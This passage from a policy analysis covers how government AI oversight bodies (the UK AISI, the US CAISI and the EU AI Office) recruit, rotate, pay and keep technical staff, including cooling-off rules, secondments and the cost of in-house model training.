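Rotating officials every few years limits regulatory capture, but the regulator loses some of what they have learned. The seven-year limit on nuclear inspectors is one compromise, though it works better for inspecting reactors than AI models.

The usefulness of rotation depends on how fast capture happens. If it can set in within three weeks, a seven-year limit is far too long, and a limit short enough to prevent it would leave no time to learn anything. The head of the Glasgow sapphire group took about a week to decide whether he trusted someone. Rotation doesn't stop people from becoming friendly, but it can break up long friendships and bring in somebody who hasn't yet got used to a company's bad habits.

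An agency can lose less knowledge by staggering the moves. Suppose three officials cover one developer, each for two years, and one of them leaves every eight months. At least one official will always have been there for 16 months or more, and each newcomer will have two colleagues to learn from. If all three changed at once, the agency would have to start again every two years. Officials who move to another developer instead of another department keep using their general skills. Such moves also raise the worry about leaks that led Anthropic to wall off METR's team, but a company may find it easier to accept an official under a legal duty of secrecy than an evaluator who sells services to its rivals.

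Who an examiner answers to may matter as much as how long she stays. In *The Death of a Regulator* (2017), Granja and Leuz studied what happened after Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, which many people blamed for being too lenient before the 2008 crisis. After stricter agencies took over its thrifts, the thrifts lent about 10 percent more to small businesses, apparently because the new supervisors made them fix weaknesses in their management. Many of the old agency's examiners had moved to the new ones, so people with the same experience seem to have supervised differently under different bosses.

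### Who works at the AI agencies

AISI is the best staffed of the three main government bodies that examine frontier models. It says it has more than 100 technical staff, including senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. AISI also says that its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

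The institute could hire such people partly because the government let it fill some jobs without the open competition that the civil service normally uses. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the institute's parent department argued that it had to set up the team quickly and couldn't find the skills elsewhere in government. The Commission agreed to a "class approval", which let AISI recruit a small number of people for certain kinds of role without asking each time. AISI used several technical and behavioural interviews to make up for the lack of competition. These exceptions last for a fixed period, so they help more with bringing knowledge in than with keeping it.

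Technical staff get a "technical talent allowance" on top of a base salary, and AISI can hire almost any nationality for technical roles. Security clearance is harder to get because it usually requires at least two years of recent UK residence, and the highest level usually requires ten. Not every job needs clearance, but a researcher who moves from San Francisco to London might wait a long time to see the most sensitive material.

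The American agency has had a much worse year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Collin Burns was its director for less than a week in April. NDTV reported in *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* that reports at the time suggested he was forced out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, and the agency has had no permanent director since. In October, the administration was planning to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

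Pay makes it hard for the agency to replace people. Federal salaries top out at around $250,000, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. The agency's whole budget would pay for 40 people at that level, with nothing left for computers or buildings. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* says that people who join AI companies straight from a PhD often receive twice the limit on pay for nearly all government workers. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to fund the agency properly and estimates that this would cost about as much as one F-35A fighter.

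American hiring rules are also a poor way to find unwritten skill. An advert for a research scientist at the agency required American citizenship and a résumé of no more than two pages, and NIST, its parent institute, warned that nobody would read a third page. A candidate can write in one line that she has watched thirty training runs and stopped a dozen, but a recruiter would need to talk to her to find out whether she judged them well.

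The EU has the strongest legal powers but a small team for its size. Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the AI Office unit that oversees frontier models at 36 people. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report, puts the whole Office at about 145 and says that supervising the most powerful models will probably need more than 150. It attributes the slow hiring to the EU's rigid pay scales. According to AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, the Commission announced 38 more people for the Office on 31 July, though it is unclear how many will work on frontier models.

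If the EU copied the NRC and put two resident inspectors in each of ten developers, it would need 20 people, more than half of that unit. Some of the remaining staff would have to read Model Reports and run tests, and the officials posted to California would be far from the colleagues who needed to hear what they learned.

The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article that draws on Politico. Matthieu Delescluse, whom the Commission appointed in January 2026, spent his career on telecoms policy, roaming charges and EU technology funding and has no direct experience in AI safety. He has a doctorate in neuroscience, so he has presumably seen experiments fail, and Collins and Evans thought that experience in a related science helped people manage work they couldn't do themselves. It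 will matter more whether his staff include people who have trained models.

The Commission can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The experts can keep up with published research without leaving their jobs, but they depend on the Commission to obtain anything unpublished. AsiaOne reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations. Article 92 doesn't spell out such a right, so an engineer may be able to decline. In any interviews that take place, 36 people who know what to ask will learn more than 150 who don't.

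### Former employers and cooling-off periods

People who know frontier models well have mostly worked for the companies that make them, and some will want to go back. Governments manage this conflict of interest by temporarily keeping officials out of certain decisions. American ethics rules generally keep new federal employees out of matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency authorises it. A criminal statute also bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, so a recruit with Anthropic shares would normally have to sell them or stay out of work that affects the company.

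British and EU rules focus more on what officials do after they leave. Both require some departing officials to get approval for a new job, and the approving body may delay the move or attach conditions.

These rules are sensible, and the thrift and Boeing cases show why a regulator needs people who are both competent and independent. But the rules hamper an AI regulator more than most. Somebody who leaves Anthropic for the American agency knows the most about Claude on her first day, but she may have to spend the next year on other companies' models. She can still use what she knows about elicitation there, provided she gives away no trade secrets. If the reports are right, Burns's departure was not a cooling-off period. His experience at Anthropic could have been the best reason to hire him, and ethics rules can limit what a person works on without the agency losing them altogether.

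### How fast the knowledge ages

Epoch AI found that between February 2024 and June 2026 the top AI model kept its lead for a median of about seven weeks. If every model led for that long, the lead would change about seven times during a one-year cooling-off period and more than 50 times during a nuclear inspector's seven-year posting.

The figure exaggerates how quickly knowledge goes out of date. It counts changes at the top of a ranking, where a new leader may differ only slightly from the old one, and two companies could swap places several times without either doing anything new. Knowledge about particular models does age quickly, though. METR's trial with developers found that AI slowed them down in early 2025, but by the end of the year its next experiment pointed towards a speed-up. An official who had learned from the first result that AI tools slow good programmers down would have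 been out of date within months.

Experience with smaller models can mislead in the same way. The Marin team relied on its experience with an 8-billion-parameter model when it left QK-norm out of a larger one, and this turned out to be a mistake. So a recruit's account of how her old company's models behave should be dated.

Other things she has learned should stay useful after the next model release, unlike the name of the best scaffold for a given model. She knows which faults teams tend to explain away, and that an unremarkable benchmark score may mean a broken tool. Collins's question about power recycling at LIGO came down to whether anyone had tested it under the conditions it would face, and former staff will have a better idea than most of which conditions their colleagues skip.

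### Secondees

Secondment, in which one employer lends a worker to another for a fixed time, deals with some of the problems of recruitment. The secondee arrives with fresh knowledge, and if the company keeps paying them, the government's pay scale no longer matters. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists guest researcher arrangements alongside ordinary federal hiring. A six-month loan would span about four changes of leader, which is better than returning after a year's exclusion.

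Secondees from a developer will return to their employer, so a regulator can hardly ask them to judge that company or its closest rival. Like Boeing's authorised engineers, they would know the subject but have a conflict of interest. They would be most useful for teaching, for instance by going through old transcripts with officials and showing them which failures came from the model and which from the test. A university researcher on loan would have fewer conflicts but could teach officials less about unreleased models.

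Governments can also lend officials to developers. An official who spent six months on a developer's training team would see many small trials and perhaps part of one large run, far short of the thirty runs the imagined engineer has watched. She would still be learning when the loan ended, but she would return knowing whom to call and what the people there worry about. The company would want guarantees about secrecy, and the agency would need to keep her away from decisions about that company for a while, which raises the cooling-off problem again.

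Recruits and secondees need practice to stay current, and a government can provide some of it itself. Hugging Face used about 438,000 GPU-hours for SmolLM3's trials, debugging and main training run. At an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour, that computing would cost about $1.1 million, around 11 percent of the American agency's annual budget and under 2 percent of AISI's. A small team that trained a similar model every year or so would learn to recognise a bad loss curve and learn from its own mistakes with data. It would also understand what a company's engineers were talking about and could teach new officials.
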